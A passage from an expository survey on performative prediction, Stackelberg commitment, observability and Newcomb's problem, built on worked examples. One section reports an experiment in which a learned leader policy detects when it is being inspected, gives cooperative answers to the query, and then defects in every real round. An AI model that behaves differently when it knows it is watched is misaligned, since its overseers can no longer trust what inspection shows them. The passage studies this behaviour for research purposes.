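Suppose the patrol can also cover any single target, which satisfies the condition. The defender's best commitment is to cover target 2 always and target 1 two-thirds of the time. The attacker then gets 3 from attacking either target and chooses target 1, which gives the defender 9.67. This is also a Nash strategy for the defender when both sides move simultaneously, but in that equilibrium the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2. If the attacker ever chose target 1 in the simultaneous game, the defender would want to cover it fully. The defender therefore uses the same strategy in both solutions, but gets almost 12 units more when the attacker observes its commitment.

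The airport patrols meet the condition because each schedule contains one target. Air marshals' schedules don't meet it, because marshals have to complete their tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would then have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and attackers would have to believe it. In experiments on games that violated the condition, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg strategy was still almost always a Nash strategy. It often wasn't a Nash strategy when they let the attacker hit several targets at once.

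### Exact agreement is rare

All these cases have a special structure, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that without such structure exact agreement almost never happens. Their result is about probability forecasts judged by a strictly proper scoring rule. Take two outcomes and squared error, and let f(p) be the true probability of the first outcome after someone forecasts p. The decoupled risk is

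J(a, b) = f(a)(1 − 2b) + b²,

so at a stable forecast p the reaction term is f′(p)(1 − 2p). It is zero only if p is one half or the slope f′(p) is zero. As stable forecasts are the points where the graph of f meets the diagonal, an interior one can be optimal only if the graph meets the diagonal at exactly one half or is exactly flat where they meet. A curve drawn at random will almost surely do neither.

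The theorem covers any number of outcomes. It assumes that the scoring rule is twice differentiable and that f is drawn at random from functions with continuous second derivatives. It also assumes that, at each interior forecast (one that gives every outcome a positive probability), the value of f and its slope in any direction have a bounded joint probability density, so no single value or slope has positive probability. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, no interior forecast is both stable and optimal.

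The proof works by counting equations and unknowns. With n outcomes, a forecast has n − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities add up to one. If a forecast is both stable and optimal, the reaction term must vanish. This happens if the forecast is the one point where the average score for an honest report is flat, such as one half in the case above, but a random f has probability zero of mapping that point to itself. Otherwise, there must be a direction in which a small change in the forecast leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged. Choosing a forecast and a direction gives (n − 1) + (n − 2) = 2n − 3 free numbers. Stability requires n − 1 equations to hold, and the unchanged probabilities require another n − 1, for a total of 2n − 2. With one more equation than unknowns, a random f almost surely has no solution.

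The two solutions may still be very close. If f(p) = 0.7 + 0.01(p − 0.7), the stable forecast is 0.7 and the optimum is about 0.702. The theorem doesn't apply to a forecast that nobody sees until the event is over, because f is then constant. To estimate typical gaps, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated random linear reactions with five outcomes, scored by squared error. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the optimal and stable forecasts had a mean of 0.15 and a median of 0.09. For comparison, moving ten percentage points from one outcome to another is a distance of 0.14. The simulated reactions weren't based on any actual audience, so real ones may differ.

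Whoever chooses the scoring rule has some control over the gap. With two outcomes, the error of an interior optimal forecast is

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p),

where g is the slope of the average score for honest reports. An exponential scoring rule keeps the ratio g/g′ constant, and the designer can make it as small as desired. But the stakes then become very uneven. To keep the error below 0.01 when f has a slope of up to 0.5, the exponential rule has to make accuracy near two-thirds more than 4,000 times as important as accuracy near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has a similar problem, and that for three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reactions of a given strength.

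### A limit on the distance

Perdomo and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the solutions that holds for models in general. It uses three quantities:

- **ε** is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between two datasets here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one has to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other.
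- **L_z** limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Shifting a case by one unit changes the loss by at most L_z.
- **γ** measures how sharply the loss curves. On any fixed data, a model at distance d from the best one has a loss at least γd²/2 higher.

Every stable model then lies within 2·L_z·ε/γ of every optimum. To see why, let d be the distance between a stable model s and an optimum o. On the data that s produces, the loss of o is at least γd²/2 higher than the loss of s. Evaluating o on the data it produces itself can lower its loss by at most L_z·ε·d. Since the performative risk of o is no higher than that of s, this reduction must cover the gap, so γd²/2 ≤ L_z·ε·d. Dividing by γd/2 gives the result. The same argument shows that the stable model's performative risk exceeds the optimum's by at most L_z·ε·d, and so by at most 2(L_z·ε)²/γ.

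For the coin, the limit is 0.25 and the actual distance is 0.133. Results like this support the common practice of looking for a stable model instead of the optimum, which Kehrenberg and colleagues treat as a separate branch of the literature. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to a loss that curves too little, which raises γ and brings the solutions closer together. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this doesn't suit forecasts, because a scoring rule with such a penalty no longer rewards honest reports, even when the forecast has no influence.

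The limit is vacuous if it is so large that every allowed model satisfies it. This happens easily because L_z has to hold for all models, including extreme ones that nobody would deploy.

### Firms with little power over the data

The sensitivity ε measures how much the data change per unit of change in the model. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) instead measures the total change, defining a firm's performative power P as the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause by switching to any model available to it. The data under any two of its models therefore differ by at most 2P, because each differs from the current data by at most P.

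A firm with little power therefore gains little from anticipating the reaction. On the data of a stable model s, the optimum o does no better than s, and evaluating o on the data it produces instead lowers its loss by at most 2·L_z·P, so the performative risk of s is at most 2·L_z·P above the minimum. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a firm fits its model only once, to the data from any earlier deployment, its risk is at most 4·L_z·P above the minimum. Neither result requires the loss to be convex.

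Competition can reduce each firm's power over the data, even though the firms together may still change everyone's data. Hardt and colleagues consider a market where each participant picks one of C similar firms at random, so a firm that changes its model affects only one participant in C. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm takes its own effect on the data into account, but that effect shrinks as C grows. If all the firms use the same model, the equilibrium approaches a stable model for the market a monopolist would face, much as the ten forecasters who shared one coin ended up close to the stable forecast. If the firms collude, they regain the monopolist's power and choose its performative optimum.

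Hardt and colleagues also use strategic classification to study what gives a firm this power. Participants change their features only as far as the benefit of being accepted, compared with their next-best option, justifies the effort, so better outside options reduce the firm's power. In a simple model with two firms and one feature, each firm's power falls to zero in a symmetric equilibrium. This result assumes that participants switch firms for any advantage, however small, and that firms never choose a model that makes a loss.

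An outsider can find a lower bound on P without knowing the firm's objective. For a video platform, the outsider can get one by measuring how much viewing changes when the platform swaps its top two recommendations, provided that what one viewer sees doesn't affect the others. A low P is sufficient for the two solutions to be close, but not necessary. The election forecaster could shift the margin a great deal, and its two solutions were still the same.

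### A stable model with the highest risk

Miller and colleagues show that a stable model can be the worst one available. In their example every case is the same number, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. The first part favours a model with the same sign as the data, and the second penalises large values of θ. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, the decoupled risk is

J(a, b) = −0.75ab + 0.5b².

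On the data from model a, the best model is b = 0.75a. This equals a only at zero, so θ = 0 is the unique stable model. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²,

which is highest at θ = 0. The optima are −1 and 1, each with a risk of −0.25.

Suppose someone has deployed θ = 1, which has a performative risk of −0.25. On the resulting data, θ = 0.75 has a lower loss, −0.281. But deploying θ = 0.75 produces weaker data, and its performative risk is −0.141. Each further refit also lowers the loss on the current data but raises the performative risk once deployed, and θ approaches 0.

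The reaction term, −0.75b, is zero at the stable model, so it can't be used to detect the gap between the two solutions. Both first-order conditions hold there, but the performative risk has a curvature of −0.5, so the stable model is a maximum of that risk. The limit on the distance between the solutions is also uninformative. L_z is the largest allowed size of θ, here 1, so the limit is 2 × 1 × 0.75/1 = 1.5, but no allowed model is more than 1 away from zero. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the limit would rise to 15 and the gap in risk would rise from 0.25 to 25. The gap grows without bound as the range widens.

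The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss with respect to θ can change with the data. Together, β and γ give two thresholds for ε. If the deployed model changes by d, the data move by at most εd, the slope of the loss changes by at most εβd, and the best refit therefore moves by at most εβd/γ. When ε is below γ/β, each refit moves less than the change that caused it, so retraining converges to a single stable model. When ε is below the second threshold, γ/(2β), the performative risk has positive curvature. The deployed and judged models change together in this risk, so the interaction between them enters the curvature twice, and the curvature is at least γ − 2εβ.

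In the example, the thresholds for ε are 0.5 and 1. When ε is below 0.5, the model θ = 0 is both stable and optimal. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, as with ε = 0.75, retraining still converges to θ = 0, but this is now the worst model, so convergence is not evidence of low performative risk.

Miller and colleagues need a further condition, mixture dominance, for the lower threshold to guarantee a convex performative risk in general. Suppose the deployed model's parameters are a weighted average of two other models' parameters. No fixed model may then have a higher loss on the resulting data than on a mixture, in the same proportions, of the data that the two models would each produce if deployed. This means that J must be convex in the deployed model as well as in the judged one. The coin meets this condition.

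For some maps the performative risk is convex however strong the reaction is. In the election example the average forecast error is 9 − 1.5θ, and changing the reaction from −0.5 to any other number keeps the error linear in θ, so its square is still convex. When the performative risk is convex, every local minimum is a global minimum, so one can find the optimum by following the slope downhill. The stable model may still not be optimal, however. The coin's performative risk is convex at ε = 0.25, but its two solutions are 0.133 apart.

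## What makes a commitment possible

For a leader to commit, the follower must find out what the leader chose, the choice must stay in place while the follower responds, and the leader must then leave it alone even when changing it looks like a gain. A forecaster who deploys the coin's optimal model, for example, has to keep it even though a different model would fit the resulting records better. Conitzer requires the commitment to be absolute and the follower to see it before moving. Using the distribution map D(θ) presupposes these conditions, since it gives the response to a model that people know about and that stays deployed.

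### The leader's advantage

When the conditions hold, a leader who may randomise does at least as well as it would in simultaneous play. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove this for every finite two-player game in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. Take any Nash equilibrium, in which the leader plays a lottery x and the follower replies with y. The leader can commit to x. Since y is a best response to x, so is every option that y uses. If the follower picks the one the leader likes most, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. Committing to some other lottery may give it more. The same argument, applied to models, gives the earlier result that no stable model has a lower performative risk than the optimum, because a deployer can always commit to the stable model.

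Von Stengel and Zamir extend the result to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately recommends one to each player, and neither gains by disobeying. Here too the leader can do as well by committing to a lottery. Each recommendation to the follower implies a conditional lottery over the leader's actions, and the recommended action is a best response to that lottery. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over the follower's possible recommendations, so at least one of them gives the leader the average or more, and the leader can commit to the corresponding lottery.

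The argument assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can usually avoid relying on this by shifting its lottery slightly, as with the 51 per cent chance of Bottom. This fails if the follower gets the same payoff whatever happens, because no lottery can then make it prefer one action to another. The earlier report *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) describes the leader's possible payoffs as an interval, which is a single number in generic games, meaning games without such coincidences among the payoffs.

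The freedom to randomise also matters. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the leader wins a unit if the sides match and loses one if they differ. A leader who commits to heads loses every time. A leader who commits to showing each side with equal probability breaks even on average, as in the Nash equilibrium. In some games, though, a leader can gain from commitment without randomising. In a game with the same leader payoffs as the game of Top and Bottom, a plain commitment to Bottom captures two-thirds of the gain from commitment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses this game and wrongly concludes that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of the gain.

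The theorem compares leading with moving at the same time, not with following. In the coin-matching game, a leader who can't randomise would much rather follow.

### Commitments that followers see imperfectly

In *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, a firm's rivals see its output exactly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover's advantage disappears if rivals see that output with a little noise. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example numerically. S is the Stackelberg action, C is the Cournot action, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

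| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets one unit more from C than from S whatever the follower plays, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they choose at the same time, both play C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

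Suppose now that the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and that the signal is right 99 times in 100. A follower who is certain that the leader will play S will treat a signal of C as an error and still play S. The leader's choice then has no effect on the reply, so the leader would rather play C, for 6 instead of 5. The follower therefore can't be certain of S. A follower who is certain of C also ignores the signal, and the leader has no reason to play anything else. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore the one from simultaneous play, even if the signal's accuracy rises to 99.99 per cent. The signal is as reliable as the predictor in the earlier Newcomb calculation, but a follower who is already certain of the leader's choice learns nothing from it.

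Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies. Turocy finds three equilibria at 99 per cent accuracy. In one of them, the leader plays S with probability 0.99. When the signal shows C, either the leader chose C or it chose S and the signal was wrong. These are equally likely, so the follower is indifferent, and it plays S about 49 per cent of the time. When the signal shows S, the follower always plays S. These replies make the leader indifferent too, and it gets 4.99 on average, almost the full Stackelberg payoff. An equilibrium of this kind exists down to 75 per cent accuracy, where the leader still gets 4.5. In the other mixed equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability 0.01 and gets 4.01.

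So with noise, the leader's advantage is still possible but no longer guaranteed. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the outcome near Stackelberg. For games with several leaders and followers, *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that generic games with small noise always have an equilibrium outcome close to at least one of the noiseless game's equilibrium outcomes.

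Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure. In each version, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. When the signal was wrong 1 per cent of the time, 13 leaders chose S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's equilibrium predicts 0 at both noise levels, while the mixed equilibrium predicts about 20 with 1 per cent noise and 18 with 10 per cent. Play therefore moved towards Stackelberg with experience, though not all the way at the higher noise level. When the leader's choice was perfectly visible, 14 leaders chose S in the last round, fewer than with 1 per cent noise. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom with a game the students had understood by the second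 round.

A follower may also have to pay to observe the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing leads to the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't observe at all. A follower who is certain what the leader's move will be won't pay to observe it, so the leader gains nothing by committing. The advantage returns if the players are not quite fully rational, which may also be why the Berlin students found it.

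Committing to a lottery brings a different difficulty, because the follower can't observe its probabilities directly. An attacker watching an airport, for example, sees patrols on particular days and has to estimate the lottery behind them. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees N independent draws from the leader's lottery and best-responds to the observed frequencies. Suppose the leader commits to the even lottery over Top and Bottom, which gave it 3.5. If N is odd, the follower sees more Top than Bottom exactly half the time. It then plays Left and the leader gets 1.5, so the leader averages 2.5, which is less than the 3 from a plain commitment to Bottom. Increasing N doesn't raise this average, because the chance of seeing more Top than Bottom is one half for every odd N.

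Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this happens generally when the leader has two actions, its best commitment is a lottery over both, and its payoff jumps at that lottery. The follower tends to be exactly indifferent at the best lottery, so the smallest error can change its reply. The leader can avoid this by moving away from the tie by an amount suited to the number of observations. If the leader plays Bottom 60 per cent of the time, a follower who has seen 101 draws picks the right reply about 98 per cent of the time, and the leader averages 3.36. If the follower has seen only 11 draws, the leader averages 2.91 and would do better by always playing Bottom. With adjusted commitments, the shortfall from the ideal payoff shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. In simulated security games with five targets, the adjusted lotteries did much better on average than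 the unadjusted Stackelberg lottery, even with many observations.

In two kinds of game, this problem doesn't hurt the leader. If the best commitment is a single action, every draw is the same, so the follower can't misread the commitment. In a zero-sum game, the leader has already planned for the worst reply, so the follower's mistakes can only help the leader. Muthukumar and Sahai also bound what a leader can gain by keeping the follower confused. That gain is also at most a constant multiple of 1/√N, so a leader with a long record has little to gain from confusing the follower.

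Bagwell's follower knows the leader's payoffs and works out what the leader would want to do, so even a tiny doubt about the signal can eliminate the advantage of commitment. Muthukumar and Sahai's follower behaves differently because it doesn't know those payoffs. It assumes the leader is committed to some lottery and only has to estimate that lottery. Loan applicants and spammers may be closer to this second follower, but they can act on their estimates only while the bank or the filter stays the same.

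### Commitments the leader would like to break

Economists met the problem of durability in monetary policy. Let π be the inflation rate a government chooses, in per cent, and let e be the rate people expect when they sign wage contracts. The government's loss is

π²/2 − b(π − e), with b = 2.

Expectations take the place of the data here, so we can write the loss as J(e, π) = π²/2 − 2(π − e), where π is inflation and e is the inflation people expected. The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, because when prices rise faster than people expected, labour becomes cheaper to employers and employment goes up for a while.

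A government with discretion chooses π after people have formed their expectations. With e fixed, the loss changes with π at the rate π − 2, so the best choice is 2 per cent whatever e is. People can work this out, so they expect 2 per cent, and the loss is 2. If the government can commit and people believe it, e equals whatever π it chooses. The loss is then π²/2, and the best choice is zero inflation, which makes the loss 0. People correctly expect inflation in both cases, so employment is the same, but discretion leaves inflation at 2 per cent.

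| Government's loss | People expect 0 | People expect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inflation of 0** | 0 | 4 |
| **Inflation of 2** | −2 | 2 |

Once people expect zero inflation, the government could lower its loss from 0 to −2 by inflating. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called plans like zero inflation time-inconsistent, meaning that they are best when the government makes them but no longer when it has to carry them out. Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) analysed the loss function used here.

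Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter (1982) called the government's situation a Newcomb problem, and so did the philosopher John Broome (1989). Like Newcomb's predictor, people form their expectation before the government acts, and they are good at predicting what it will do. In the table, inflating is better by two units in each column, just as taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

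Unlike Nozick's agent, a government faces the same choice again. In Barro and Gordon's model, people who have seen a broken promise expect 2 per cent inflation in the following period and then trust the government again. Suppose the government gives the next period a weight of 0.9. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains it 2 now and loses it 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 later, so people won't believe the promise. A promise of rate r is credible only if the immediate gain, (2 − r)²/2, is no more than the later loss, 0.9(4 − r²)/2, so r must be at least 2 × 0.1/1.9, or about 0.105 per cent. Reputation can therefore bring inflation most of the way down from 2 per cent to zero, the commitment outcome. If the government gives the next period a weight of only 0.5, the lowest credible rate is 0.67 per cent.

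A partial commitment can help too. If a law caps inflation at 1 per cent but leaves the government free below that, the government will set inflation at the cap, people will expect it to, and the loss will be 0.5. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* analyses leaders who can commit to a set of actions but not to a single action. If the sets divide the leader's options into consecutive ranges, its payoff lies between the simultaneous-move and Stackelberg payoffs, as it does with the cap. With other collections of sets, the leader can get less than its worst simultaneous-move payoff.

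Designers of learning systems face a version of this choice when they decide which promises a leader may make. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2026) discusses a method for designing incentive contracts that looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes any promise the leader would later want to revise. The leader can get less from such a method than from a binding commitment. Similarly, if the bank refits its model automatically every month, it has the same discretion as the government, and it can't stay at a performative optimum that isn't also stable.

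### The slower side leads

Whether a choice lasts long enough to be a commitment depends on how fast the other side moves. A spam filter that stays in place for months is a commitment if spammers change their messages every week. If the company retrains the filter every few hours, the order reverses. The filter then adapts to each week's messages, so a spammer should choose messages by predicting how the filter will change in response. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives a real case from ride-hailing, in which drivers led and the platform's pricing algorithm followed. Drivers were known to log off together, wait for the algorithm to register a shortage, and return when fares had gone up.

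In Zrnic and colleagues' model, a population adjusts its behaviour at a fixed rate, and the decision-maker chooses whether to update more slowly or more quickly than the population. The faster side has time to settle on its best response between the slower side's updates, so the slower side faces the leader's problem. Zrnic and colleagues prove that a slow decision-maker reaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads, while a fast one reaches the equilibrium in which the population leads.

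The theorem's assumptions depend on which side is slower. A slow decision-maker doesn't need to know how people respond. It deploys slightly perturbed models, measures the loss after people have adapted, and adjusts the model in the direction that seems to reduce that loss. If its performative risk is convex, the bound on its average excess risk over T updates falls in proportion to T^(−1/4), so a tenfold reduction in the bound takes 10,000 times as many updates. A fast decision-maker can simply refit by gradient descent, but the result then requires more of the population. Zrnic and colleagues assume that people's average loss approaches that of the best fixed behaviour, taking into account the model that the decision-maker would fit in response to each behaviour. In the coin and bank examples, retraining led to the stable model because nobody anticipated the refit. If people do anticipate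 it, the same retraining can lead to a different model.

It may even end somewhere better for both sides. Zrnic and colleagues show this with a linear regression. Take a single feature x with mean 0 and variance 1, and an outcome equal to x plus noise. People want a high prediction, and each can raise the feature by up to 2. If everyone raises it by m and the model gives it a weight θ, the part of the loss that depends on their choices is

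½[(1 − θ)² + m²θ²],

and people gain mθ.

If the decision-maker leads, any positive weight makes people raise the feature by the full 2, so the best weight is 0.2, with a loss of 0.4 and a gain to people of 0.4. This weight is also performatively stable, since it is the best fit to the data it produces. If people lead instead, they know that the decision-maker will refit to whatever they do. When they raise the feature by m, the refitted weight is 1/(1 + m²) and their gain is m/(1 + m²), so they choose m = 1, which maximizes the gain. The weight is then 0.5, the loss falls to 0.25 and the gain rises to 0.5. People exaggerate less because exaggeration makes the decision-maker discount the feature.

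The Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide at 0.2 here, and both sides prefer a third outcome that satisfies neither definition. The performative optimum is the best model to commit to, but a decision-maker who refits quickly in effect commits to a rule for responding to people's behaviour, which gives people a reason to hold back. This works only while people believe the decision-maker will follow the rule. If they expected the weight to stay at 0.5, they would raise the feature by 2. The example also depends on the regression having no constant term. A constant could subtract a shift shared by everyone, and the order of play would no longer matter.

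For logistic regression, a standard method of classification, Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming anything about the original data. Only people whose true class is negative can change their features, again within a fixed limit. Both they and the decision-maker do at least as well when the people lead. In simulations with 100 data points and 50,000 rounds, both sides did strictly better with the people leading when the limit was generous and the positive class made up 10 or 50 per cent of the data. The two equilibria coincided when the positive class made up 90 per cent or the limit was halved. In simulations that replaced the limit with a penalty that rises with the size of the change, both sides again preferred the people to lead if the penalty was small.

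"Both sides" needs care in the classification case, because the population's payoff counts only what manipulators such as spammers gain and leaves out the senders of legitimate mail. Zrnic and colleagues say the effect of the reversed order on the wider population still needs study. They also assume that the decision-maker can tell how fast people adapt and can adapt faster than they do, which fits a large online platform better than a school.

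Speed also matters when both sides are programs. Garrido-Merchán notes that training a model against an adversary is a Stackelberg game if the adversary finishes optimising before each update of the model, and a simultaneous game if the two update at the same rate. The two games can have different solutions, so the relative update rate in the training loop can determine which solution the model learns.

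### A learner that shows one policy and plays another

A leader can also fail to commit by behaving differently when the follower is watching. Gerstgrasser and colleagues built a small test of this with a five-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

Before play begins, the follower queries the leader's policy for the action it would take in the opening round, after the follower has cooperated, and after the follower has defected. The follower, a network trained earlier against all eight possible sets of answers, then chooses how to play. The leader learns by trial and error which policy earns the most. In one version, the leader's input is only the state of the game, so it can't distinguish a query from a real round. In the other, the input includes an extra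 bit that distinguishes them.

Every leader without the extra bit ended at −0.8 per round. A leader gets this score if it defects in the first round and then copies the follower's last move, while the follower cooperates throughout. Cooperating throughout is the follower's best reply in this test because each player can react only to the other's previous move. A follower that could count the rounds would defect in the last one. Every leader with the extra bit ended at 0, the highest payoff in the game. Its answers led the follower to cooperate, and it then defected in all five rounds. The result held in all 25 training runs.

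The leader's training rewarded a high score, not deception itself, but with the extra bit the highest score came from having two policies. The follower was easy to fool because the answers had always been true in its own training, and it could not learn from what happened afterwards. A follower who understood the leader's incentives would ignore the answers and defect, leaving the leader with −2 per round. Muthukumar and Sahai's limit on the gains from misleading a follower does not apply here, because it covers only draws from the policy the leader will really play.

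Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevent the problem by requiring the leader to use the same rule for a given game history, whether it is answering a question or playing. They prove that under this restriction the leader's best policy is also its best commitment against that follower. But the designers of the simulation impose this restriction. Outside a simulation, a follower who inspects a policy before relying on it has to make sure the leader can't recognise the inspection.

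### When both sides try to lead

Leadership is often worth competing for. In another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, two programs played a version of the Atari game *Space Invaders* in which they could trade ammunition. Making either the seller or the buyer the leader moved prices in that program's favour.

In Cournot's market, two firms can lose all their profit if both insist on leading. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one leads, it produces 6 and earns 18, while its rival responds by producing 3 and earns 9. But if both produce 6, each expecting the other to follow, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

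Each firm has chosen a leader's output, but neither leads, because neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Simultaneous commitments are themselves moves in a game, and that game has its own Nash equilibria. Suppose each firm must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to commit to 6 or to wait and respond. If both wait, they play the original simultaneous game and earn 16 each. A firm does better to commit if the other waits (18 instead of 16) and to wait if the other commits (9 instead of 0). There are therefore two equilibria in which one firm leads, and each firm prefers to be the leader. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each firm commits with probability 2/11. Both then commit about one time in thirty and earn 0, and each firm's average profit is 14.7, less than the 16 it would earn if neither could commit.

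If the decision-maker and the population could both choose their speed, and both wanted to lead, each would try to be slower than the other. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this contest by letting only the decision-maker choose. In their regression example, the contest wouldn't arise anyway, because both sides want the population to lead.

Unlike the firms, the two forecasters who share a coin would each rather the other committed first. In their Nash equilibrium, each uses θ = 0.32 and has a risk of 0.1732. If one commits first, it chooses θ = 0.329, because a more lopsided coin also leads the other to exaggerate a little more. The leader's risk falls to 0.1731 and the follower's to 0.1724. If both choose the leader's model, each has a risk of 0.1725, so this time both do better than in simultaneous play.

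## Judging policies and judging acts in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent chooses, using a forecast based on what it knows about the agent. The agent moves second, as a follower does, but can't see the forecast. If the agent's way of choosing is predictable, the predictor responds to it much as a follower responds to a leader's commitment. Policy-level evaluation ranks ways of choosing by how well agents who use them do, while act-level evaluation ranks the two acts with the boxes already filled.

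### A predictor who gains by being right

The problem becomes a game if the predictor gets 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Forecast: both boxes | Forecast: one box |
|---|---|---|
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000, 1 | $1,001,000, 0 |
| **Take one box** | $0, 0 | $1,000,000, 1 |

Taking both boxes corresponds to Top in the game of Top and Bottom, and forecasting both boxes corresponds to Left. The agent's four outcomes have the same ranking as the leader's payoffs of 2, 4, 1 and 3, and the predictor's payoffs equal the follower's.

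If the agent and the predictor choose without seeing each other's choice, taking both boxes is the agent's dominant strategy. The predictor expects this, so the agent gets $1,000. This is the only Nash equilibrium. If the agent can commit to taking one box and the predictor knows it, the agent gets $1,000,000.

As before, a lottery would do slightly better than always taking one box. If the agent takes one box half the time and the predictor breaks the tie by forecasting one box, the agent averages $1,000,500. This assumes that the predictor knows the odds but not the outcome. Nozick removed this advantage with a rule that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the agent will randomise. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) adopts the same rule. The even lottery then averages only $500, and the best commitment is to take one box for certain. *Decisions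 in Dynamic Settings* allows for either a heavy penalty on randomising or a deterministic world in which the agent can't randomise.

The predictor doesn't have to be very good for one-boxers to end up richer. If it is right with probability α about each kind of agent, one-boxers average α × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − α) × $1,000,000. One-boxers do better when

2α − 1 > 0.001,

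so when α is above 50.05 per cent. At exactly that accuracy, both groups average $500,500.

Lewis's condition in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) is that the million must be more probable given one box than given both, by more than 0.001. The predictor doesn't have to be equally accurate for the two groups. Suppose it recognises every one-boxer but only one two-boxer in a hundred. One-boxers then get $1,000,000, and two-boxers average $991,000. Lewis accepts that one-boxers can expect to be richer but still recommends taking both boxes, so the averages alone don't settle what the agent should do.

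### The argument for the parallel

The case for matching the two kinds of evaluation with the two solutions has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The predictor responds to the rule by which the agent chooses. It can't respond to the act, which hasn't happened yet.
2. Act-level evaluation holds the forecast fixed, because the forecast is settled by the time the agent acts.
3. Policy-level evaluation lets the forecast vary, because agents with different rules get different forecasts.
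4. Act-level evaluation therefore selects a best response, and policy-level evaluation selects the best commitment.

The decoupled risk J(a, b) makes this distinction precise. Here a is the rule the predictor has responded to, b is the act being judged, and the loss is minus the agent's winnings. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are as follows.

| | Act: one box | Act: both boxes |
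|---|---|---|
| **Rule: one box** | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| **Rule: both boxes** | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Act-level evaluation compares the cells within a row, where taking both boxes is always $1,000 better. Two-boxing is stable because an agent with that rule can't do better within its own row. Policy-level evaluation compares the two cells on the diagonal, as the search for a performative optimum does. The $991,000 would go to an agent whose rule is to take one box but who takes both anyway. Much of the dispute is over whether an agent can count on reaching that cell.

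Evidential decision theory ranks acts but also recommends taking one box, so one-boxing alone doesn't show that an agent judges policies. A variant by Allan Gibbard and William Harper separates the two approaches by making both boxes transparent. An evidential agent who can see the contents learns nothing about them from its choice, so it takes both boxes, as a causal agent does.

A rule for this variant must specify what the agent does in response to each thing it might see. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, works out how a nearly infallible predictor would treat each rule.

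| Rule | Forecasts that would come true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever it sees | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, whatever it sees | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| One box if the million is there, otherwise both | Either | $1,000 if the predictor is stingy |
| Both boxes if the million is there, otherwise one | Neither | The predictor doesn't let this agent play |

The last two rules correspond to the bank run, which had several accurate forecasts, and the jumping outcome, which had none. Only an agent that would leave a visible $1,000 behind gets the million, so policy-level evaluation favours leaving the $1,000, although both standard act-level theories reject that choice.

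### Theories that judge policies

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, uses a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume, to argue for evaluating policies. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the neighbour's a week later, and both do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help only if they expect help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once the first harvest is in, returning the help would take work and bring the farmer no benefit. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar. If the farmer always does what is best at the time of acting, and knows this, the farmer cannot sincerely promise to return the help, so each harvests alone.

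The farmer's outcomes have the same order as the agent's in Newcomb's problem. The farmer's best outcome is receiving help without returning it, followed by exchanging help, harvesting alone, and helping without having received help. The farmer also acts second, after the neighbour predicts what the farmer will do and decides whether to help.
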